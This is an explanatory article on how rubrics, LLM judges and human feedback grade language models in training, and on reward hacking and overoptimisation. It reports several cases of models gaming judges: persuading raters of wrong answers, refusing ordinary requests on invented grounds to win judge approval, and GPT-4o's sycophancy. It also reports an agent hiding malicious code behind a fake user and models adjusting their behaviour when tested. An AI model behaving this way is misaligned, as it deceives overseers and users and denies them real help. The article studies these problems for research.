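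One request can combine all four. Suppose a patient asks whether to have a knee operation. The advice could be worded well in many ways. The scan has a correct reading, which the judge may not know. Whether the operation succeeded will be clear in ten years. The patient has to decide how much pain relief would justify a small risk. A judge that gives one overall grade has to combine all of this, so developers often split the grade into parts.

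### How a rubric turns into a grade

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, usually with a weight for each. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the method, describes rubrics written by experts, by language models, and by the two together. It calls the smallest criteria atomic. For each of these, the judge decides whether something is true of the answer rather than how good the answer is.

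HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own rubric, a list of grading criteria written by physicians. Having experts write rubrics for the tens of thousands of prompts in a training run is too expensive, so models write many of the rubrics used in training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several leading models propose criteria for each question about an image, then merged the proposals into one list.

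A language model then checks the answer against the list. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge reads the prompt, the answer and all the criteria together. For each criterion it writes an explanation and then a yes or no, and an answer must meet both parts of a two-part criterion to get a yes. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) instead checks each criterion in a separate request, so that a good impression on one point doesn't affect the verdict on another. Its judge may also reply that it cannot assess a criterion.

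Programs can do some of the checking. If the answer should contain a particular time of day, Yu and colleagues use a language model to extract the time from the answer and a program to compare it with the correct time. They don't show the language model the correct time, because the model might copy it instead of reading the answer.

These verdicts often differ from those of human markers. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on students' answers to university chemistry questions, which people had already marked against 27 criteria. It agreed with the human verdict on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. A much smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for this kind of marking reached 86.8%.

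The last step combines the verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues use the formula

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it does not. An answer therefore earns credit for each good feature it has and each listed fault it avoids.

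Suppose somebody has had a headache for three days and asks what to do. The rubric might be:

| Criterion | Weight | Holds for the answer? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Asks which medicines the person already takes | 3 | no | 0 |
| Suggests rest and fluids | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Claims to know the cause for certain | −4 | no | 4 |

The answer earns 11 of 14 points, a grade of 0.79. If it also claimed to know the cause, it would get 7 of 14, or 0.50.

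Rao and Callison-Burch subtract penalties from credits and divide by the positive weights alone. The same answer then gets 7 out of 10, or 0.70, and the overconfident version gets 0.30. Despite the different grades, GRPO's advantages are the same under both methods unless an answer's penalties exceed its credits, because for any one prompt both grades rise linearly with credits minus penalties. Rao and Callison-Burch raise negative grades to zero, so a bad answer and a worse one can get the same grade.

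A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for a serious omission with several minor merits. Yu and colleagues prevent this by marking some criteria as essential and giving zero to any answer that fails one. If asking about medicines were essential, the headache answer would score zero. But the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail an essential criterion.

### Results of training with rubrics

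*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) extended reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks by giving each prompt its own criteria, according to *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026). Later experiments have found gains, many of them modest.

Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow complicated instructions. They used 402 prompts, each with seven or eight expert-written criteria, and kept a fifth of the prompts for testing. Grading with Gemini 3 Flash cost about $12. The average training grade rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell during the last two. On the 81 test prompts, the best saved version of the model scored 0.795, up from 0.756, and 30 of its answers met every criterion, up from 21.

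That gain is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to pick the best version and to measure its gain. When GPT-5.4-mini graded a new set of answers, the gain was 0.023, which could have been due to chance. Style and format improved most, but the model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

MetaRubric revises its rubrics as the model learns. Fan and Yoon designed it after seeing judges give credit for content that was missing from an answer. In one case, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived, but the judge passed an answer that only remarked that guidelines vary by region. To prevent this, their judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, and uses the lowest.

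After each stage of training, the method changes the rubrics in two ways. It gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model being trained fails more often than average, within limits that stop an optional criterion from outweighing a necessary one. It also uses a language model to propose clearer wording for criteria that the answers have shown to be ambiguous. The program accepts a new wording only if it brings the judge's grades closer to those of a panel of stronger models on answers held back from training, and if a separate check finds that the meaning has not changed.

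Fan and Yoon tested the method on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions whose correct answer is yes, no or maybe. A rubric guided the training, but the test has an answer key. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Before training | GRPO with a fixed rubric | Best of three other training algorithms | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
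| Gemma-e2b | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 points but the best alternative by only 0.2 to 1.8. Fan and Yoon ran each setting once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Fan and Yoon also trained a new copy of the 4-billion-parameter model with the finished rubrics, which were kept fixed. On the hardest HealthBench questions, it scored 9.0, barely above the 8.8 it scored before training. The model that had trained while the rubrics changed scored 13.0. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions helped because they matched the mistakes the model was making at the time.

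### What rubrics miss

The headache answer could recommend a dangerous dose of a painkiller and still score 0.79, because no criterion mentions doses. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list all the ways an answer could be wrong, misleading or tedious.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The physicians' criteria for HealthBench were more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

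They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with a strong judge. Three leading models compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

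The judges in both comparisons were language models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked them against human experts on individual criteria, but that does not show that experts would share the judges' overall preference. The link between lopsided rubrics and worse answers is also only a correlation. By contrast, the test answers from Rao and Callison-Burch's model became a third shorter, perhaps because instructions about format and style give less reason to pile up facts.

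Adding a criterion against long answers may not be enough, because the judge still has to recognize when an answer is too long. In another test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash identified 70% of the chatbot replies labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long. Judges that use rubrics can also have the same faults as any other judge used in training, including errors that the model learns to exploit.

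### Using the probability of a known answer

For some questions, developers have a good answer but no program that can recognise other ways of putting it. A reference answer might say "because the demand for housing fell", and a correct reply might say "fewer people wanted to buy homes". One solution uses the policy's own probabilities as the judge. The model writes out its reasoning $z$, and the training program then measures how probable the reference answer $y^*$ has become:

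$$r(z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

*DARL* (2026) describes rewards based on how probable the reference answer is after a line of reasoning. If the model assigns the reference answer a probability of 40% after one line of reasoning and 5% after another, the first gets the higher grade. Nobody has to decide whether a differently worded answer means the same thing as the reference.

*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) grades the model's final answer in a similar way. The grade is the average probability that the model would produce the reference answer, given the answer it has just written. An identical or closely related answer should make the reference more probable, so a partly correct answer can earn partial credit.

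The first version combines copying with grading. Averaged over all the reasoning the model might write, the grade is

$$\sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

This is the total probability that the model will end with the reference answer. Supervised fine-tuning on that answer would train the model to raise the logarithm of this probability. Unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, nobody supplies the reasoning, so the model has to find reasoning that leads to the answer.

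The method therefore helps when many wordings are acceptable, but somebody must still supply a good answer, and it works best when that answer is short. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) notes that two earlier such methods, VeriFree and RLPR, used only data with answers of about ten words. A 300-token reference answer has a probability of about 2 in $10^{14}$ even if the model gives each token 90%. Averaging over the tokens avoids such tiny numbers, but most tokens in a long answer concern its wording, so the grade would mainly reward reasoning that makes that exact text easier to predict.

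### When judges disagree

Judges can disagree even about a single criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark reports from three AI research assistants against 931 criteria. The two judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.53). They disagreed on 14% to 15% of the criteria about depth or listing things, but on 27.9% of those about critical analysis.

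If such disagreements come from mistakes, a majority vote can help, but only if the voters are competent. On labeled chatbot replies, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right label 60.4% of the time, while a majority vote of Gemini and two weaker models did so 57.1% of the time.

Disagreements about taste need not involve any mistake. Suppose three people rank three poems:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
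- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Each person's preferences are consistent, yet two out of three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A score that agreed with the majority on every pair would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. Asking more people with the same mix of tastes would not change this.

A reward model trained on these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula fits them best by giving all three poems the same score. It then predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair has a two-to-one majority. The result is worse if developers collect only comparisons of A with B and B with C. The formula multiplies the odds from those two pairs to get four to one, so the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do.

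A single score can serve some users badly even without a cycle. If 70% of users want short answers and 30% want long ones, the reward model scores short answers higher, and training makes answers shorter for everyone. More comparisons would measure the 70% more precisely without helping the other 30%. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes an alternative called jury learning, which other researchers introduced in 2022. A model learns to predict each annotator's verdict separately, and developers choose which groups should decide and in what proportion, a choice they still have to justify.

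### Three roles for human judges

Coyne argues that developers can't decide how to choose annotators or combine their verdicts until they know why those verdicts should count. He distinguishes three possible roles.

Annotators may be used to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to grade. In that case, the designers should choose annotators who tend to agree with them, and may overrule any who get a case wrong. InstructGPT's developers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

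Annotators may instead provide *evidence*. If the question is whether medical advice is safe, developers need people with relevant expertise, and agreement among them is a good sign. If the question is what the public finds offensive, developers need a representative sample. If that sample splits 60–40, the split is part of the finding, and recording only the majority's answer would lose it. Of the work Coyne surveys, Anthropic's from 2022 comes closest to using annotators this way, because the company mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

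In the third role, annotators have *authority*. Their verdict gives even developers who think it is wrong a reason to change the model, much as a legislature's decision binds people who voted against it. Coyne does not think a single annotator has such authority. A group might have it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developers had agreed to follow its decisions. He adds that developers seldom explicitly agree to this.

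How to respond to the cycle of poems depends on which of the three roles the raters have. If they extend the designers' judgement, the designers can pick the winner. If they are evidence of public taste, the developers should record the split. If they have authority, somebody has to agree on a voting rule with them first, because majority rule alone produces no winner.

Many projects mix incompatible annotator roles. Developers who choose annotators for agreeing with them cannot also claim that those annotators speak for the public. Coyne warns that such a claim can make the annotators seem responsible for harmful output even though the developers kept control throughout. If instructions are vague and only ask for answers that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some annotators may apply company policy, others their own views, and others what they think most people believe. Coyne suggests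 that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

When a language model replaces human annotators, there is still a question of whose views the grades reflect. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and a model judges answers by them. Coyne sees the principles as an extension of the developers' views, while the way the model applies them reflects its pretraining data. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group from outside the company chooses the principles.

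His main recommendation is to separate the parts of a judgement and choose a role for each. For the knee operation, specialists could judge whether the medical facts are right, the company could decide on the tone, and a representative group could consider how strongly a model should steer patients towards caution. A rubric already has separate criteria, so developers could send each one to the appropriate judges. They would still have to decide how much weight to give each criterion, which also involves values.

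### Progress on verifiable and open-ended tasks

If models learn mainly where grades are reliable, their progress should be uneven. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and performance on open-ended tasks.

Their main evidence is an experiment they ran with other researchers, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers they wrote scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out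 of 6, both clear rejections. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both points.

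*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test in which scientists at US national laboratories each proposed a follow-up to their own research and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. The lists served as rubrics because nobody had a reference answer. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

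Xuan (2026), in *REE*, reports on 100 research problems from 23 fields in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. The problems were open-ended in that agents could try any method, but each problem had a measured score to aim for. Most of the best solutions adapted or combined known methods. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The task was long and messy, but it had a clear end point.

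These successes fit the idea that a firm measure of success helps, but such a measure is not always enough. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The researchers could measure the improvement directly, yet the best attempts achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gain. Research does not always lag behind coding, either. According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting several hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

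A poor judge also doesn't fully explain why the papers were rejected. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the authors later pointed out. Over dozens of rounds, the agents mostly responded to this useful criticism by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

The evidence for a gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is growing. The studies used different models and different standards, and meeting every condition a scientist sets is harder than beating one existing solution. To measure a trend, researchers would have to give successive models the same kind of open-ended test, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

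## What happens when the model learns the judge's mistakes

A mistaken high grade has the same effect in training as a deserved one, so the model becomes more likely to repeat a wrong answer that gets full marks. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns high grades by exploiting a flaw in the judge, and *overoptimisation* when grades keep rising while true quality falls.

### Why training finds the errors

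Suppose one answer in a thousand has some feature that the judge overrates. Answers with the feature get a grade of 1, while the others average 0.6. If each round of training makes answers more frequent in proportion to their grades, the odds of the feature grow by a factor of about 1.7 per round. After 14 rounds, more than half of the answers have it, even if the model has no information about the judge.

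A wrong target answer does less damage than a judge's mistake. If one target in a thousand has the same fault, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the fault about one time in a thousand. With more training, the model copies the targets more closely, but the fault doesn't become more common than it is in the data. When a judge grades the answers, an error that was rare at the start can spread to most of the model's output if it earns better grades than good work does.

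Experiments comparing policies of different sizes have not so far shown that larger ones find more of these errors, though none used a policy that is large by today's standards. A more capable model might still find more, because it can write a wider range of answers and better infer what the judge rewards.

### Quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge answers throughout many training runs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. This large model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as judges. They then optimized a policy against each small judge, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning,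 and scored the results with the large model.

The small judges' scores kept climbing. The large judge's scores climbed at first and later fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the improved policy and the starting one, and let $R(d)$ be the gain in true quality. The formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

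The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how fast the judge's errors reduce that gain. In best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

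For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each distance $d$ corresponds to a number of answers $n$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, quality peaks at $d = 2$, where picking the best of about 150 answers gives a gain of 1. At $d = 3$, picking the best of about 22,000 answers gives a gain of only 0.75. The answer picked from the larger batch gets a higher score from the judge but is worse on average.

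Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Larger judges had smaller values of $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. Judges of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

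Random noise in the grades explains why quality rises more slowly than the judge's score. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, the expected gain in quality is

$$\text{gain in score} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

When the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Quality still rises with score, so this kind of noise cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers for this reason in other experiments.

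Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less because it started out better. They had expected it to overoptimise faster, but quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both policies, and the gap between the two judges' scores was nearly the same. They caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

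### What later measurements added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which do not train a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence, but a parabola in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The evidence for the curve's shape is therefore stronger than for the exact formula.

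Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain from training on $M$ comparisons with a KL divergence of at most $K$ cannot exceed

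$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible answers that would suit a given prompt. The limit arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Even a perfect judge could only pick the best of those, and the best of $m$ random draws from a bell curve is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. The limit therefore grows slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

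The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality and trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each judge, the researchers found the highest quality that best-of-n sampling could reach. With the smallest judge, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The peak clearly grows slowly with $M$, but the square root is less certain because a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The researchers added comparisons by adding new prompts, so part of the improvement may come from more varied prompts. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

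### Wrong answers that convince people

These experiments used a reward model to define true quality, so they could not include the mistakes people make. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect directly on people, using two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against either a reward model built from people's judgements on this task or a general one built from users' choices between chatbot answers. Then 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it.

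In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. In a pilot study, such raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them during training with a judge that accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests in the problem's full test suite. This judge agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another.

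Training hardly improved correctness on either task, but people approved of the answers more often:

| Task and training judge | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
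| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With two possible verdicts, guessing gives an error rate of 50%, so the raters in the second row did worse than chance. They had not become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the raters got worse, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible people do not explain the result.

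The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and often passed every test the rater tried. A detector that examines a model's internal activity had earlier found planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these programs.

The experiment used small models, and the raters would probably have done better with more time. The correct answers came from people who worked without a time limit. But companies normally limit raters' time when they collect feedback, and Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a few answers can be misled in the same way.

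### Gains that stronger judges do not confirm

A rubric ought to leave less room for a persuasive wrong answer. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with two different judges. They compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which played no part in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% of both.

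Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured what share of them (by weight) all three panel models judged that the policy's answers did not meet. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

Scores on HealthBench showed the same pattern. Under the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. The researchers repeated the medical experiment with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of rejected credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the larger policies did not exploit the judge more.

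The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, and when it was on topic but didn't make the required point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, in almost the same proportions.

A better judge could not fix the rubrics, which rewarded adding content far more than avoiding errors. When the panel compared answers without the rubric, overall quality in medicine had fallen by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it had fallen by 1.65 and 0.31 points. The researchers ran each setting only once, and the panel may share some of the training judges' mistakes.

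### Judges that reason before they grade

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a shared mistake can matter. The researchers studied general chatbot requests, which have no answer key. The model gpt-oss-120b set the standard of quality by scoring answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, then used these models as judges for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

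Most policies trained against judges that scored immediately eventually got the full 9 points from their judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling sharply. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although larger judges delayed the fall and led to a higher peak. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each request did not prevent the fall.

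During training against the reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, without falling. But the policy based on Llama 3.1 had learned to refuse ordinary requests on invented grounds and to add text assuring the judge that this was the right response. The researchers found this consistently in more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but it still gave these answers high scores.

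The answers also got undeservedly high scores from GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular test of chatbots, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the test's harder prompts. Another policy used similar tricks but was trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers. It scored 86.2% on the harder prompts and 90.8% on creative writing. The policies that started from Qwen models scored much lower on this test, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

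Researchers who use a strong model to define quality can therefore mistake a successful trick for real improvement. Testing a judge on ordinary answers doesn't reliably prevent this either. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the two judges produced very different policies, because training led to answers unlike those in the agreement test.

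### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

A judge can also accurately measure the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

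OpenAI traced the problem to its grades. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened its main reward signal, and the company concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

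A thumbs-up shows how someone felt just after reading an answer. A person encouraged to follow a bad plan may be pleased at the time and regret it a month later, but the rating doesn't capture that regret. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study tried to find the correct answer and failed, whereas ChatGPT's users were only saying whether they liked the reply.

The checks before release had much the same weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's automatic tests missed the problem and that some testers felt the model was slightly "off". OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well to it in trials against the previous version. In *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe says he thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

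### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls. The training judge's scores usually keep rising after quality peaks, so developers need another measure to tell when to stop. People or stronger models can grade a sample of answers at intervals, as the panel did for Mahmoud and colleagues, but this is expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ with the rubric $C$ in view, and a program measures how much less probable those answers are without the rubric:

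$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)\big] \text{ per token}$$

The difference is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped improving partway through training. In all four main runs, it reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Stopping training there avoids the later damage, but the policy learns nothing further from that judge.

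The evidence for limiting drift from the starting model is weaker than the method's popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve quality at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked like early stopping. They warn that this may depend on their settings. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a penalty did not prevent reward hacking. Training still needs some limit, and the theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests that it should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

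Developers can also refresh the judge by collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers. This teaches the judge about the kinds of answer it had not seen before. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If $k$ successive judges each cover a distance of $d/k$, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

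This is $\beta d \log k$ more than a single judge would give. The estimate assumes that every new judge is as useful as the first, which would make the highest possible quality proportional to the number of judges. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that quality cannot keep growing this way indefinitely, and they did not test the estimate. Refreshing the judge also doesn't remove ordinary noise in the grades. If the people who supply the new comparisons are misled, the new judge will learn their mistakes.

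Using several judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which combining reward models reduced overoptimisation, including *Helping or herding?* by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023). According to that paper's subtitle, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. The approach is limited when the same trick works on every judge, as some tricks did on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. However, both models come from OpenAI, and a judge from another developer might have noticed those tricks.

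Reference answers are the remedy with the clearest evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on true correctness, using the answer key or the full set of tests, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. But this remedy requires answers or tests, which aren't available for many of the tasks where people are easiest to mislead.

### How serious the problem is

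At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed where this could lead. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that they consider training from human feedback a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people. Field writes that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex. Christiano told the audience he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years.

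His example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude posted malicious code to complete a task. It then hid what it had done and created a fake user to persuade the person in charge of the software to accept the code. The test shows an agent deceiving people to reach a goal, but it doesn't show that training on flawed grades caused the behaviour.

Christiano also said in the lectures that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Early stopping and refreshed judges both depend on measuring true quality, so a model that behaves well only during the measurement would defeat them.

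The experiments give reason to think the problem is manageable. Overoptimisation has followed smooth curves that researchers could partly predict, and larger policies did not exploit their judges more in either of the two studies that compared sizes. A stronger judge kept the share of undeserved credit low and steady. OpenAI began to withdraw the faulty GPT-4o update three days after releasing it. If these patterns continue, developers can control the problem by improving their judges, checking the results independently and stopping training in time.

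Christiano accepts part of this. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks better graders and repairs to known exploits will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano gives no current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. He puts the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

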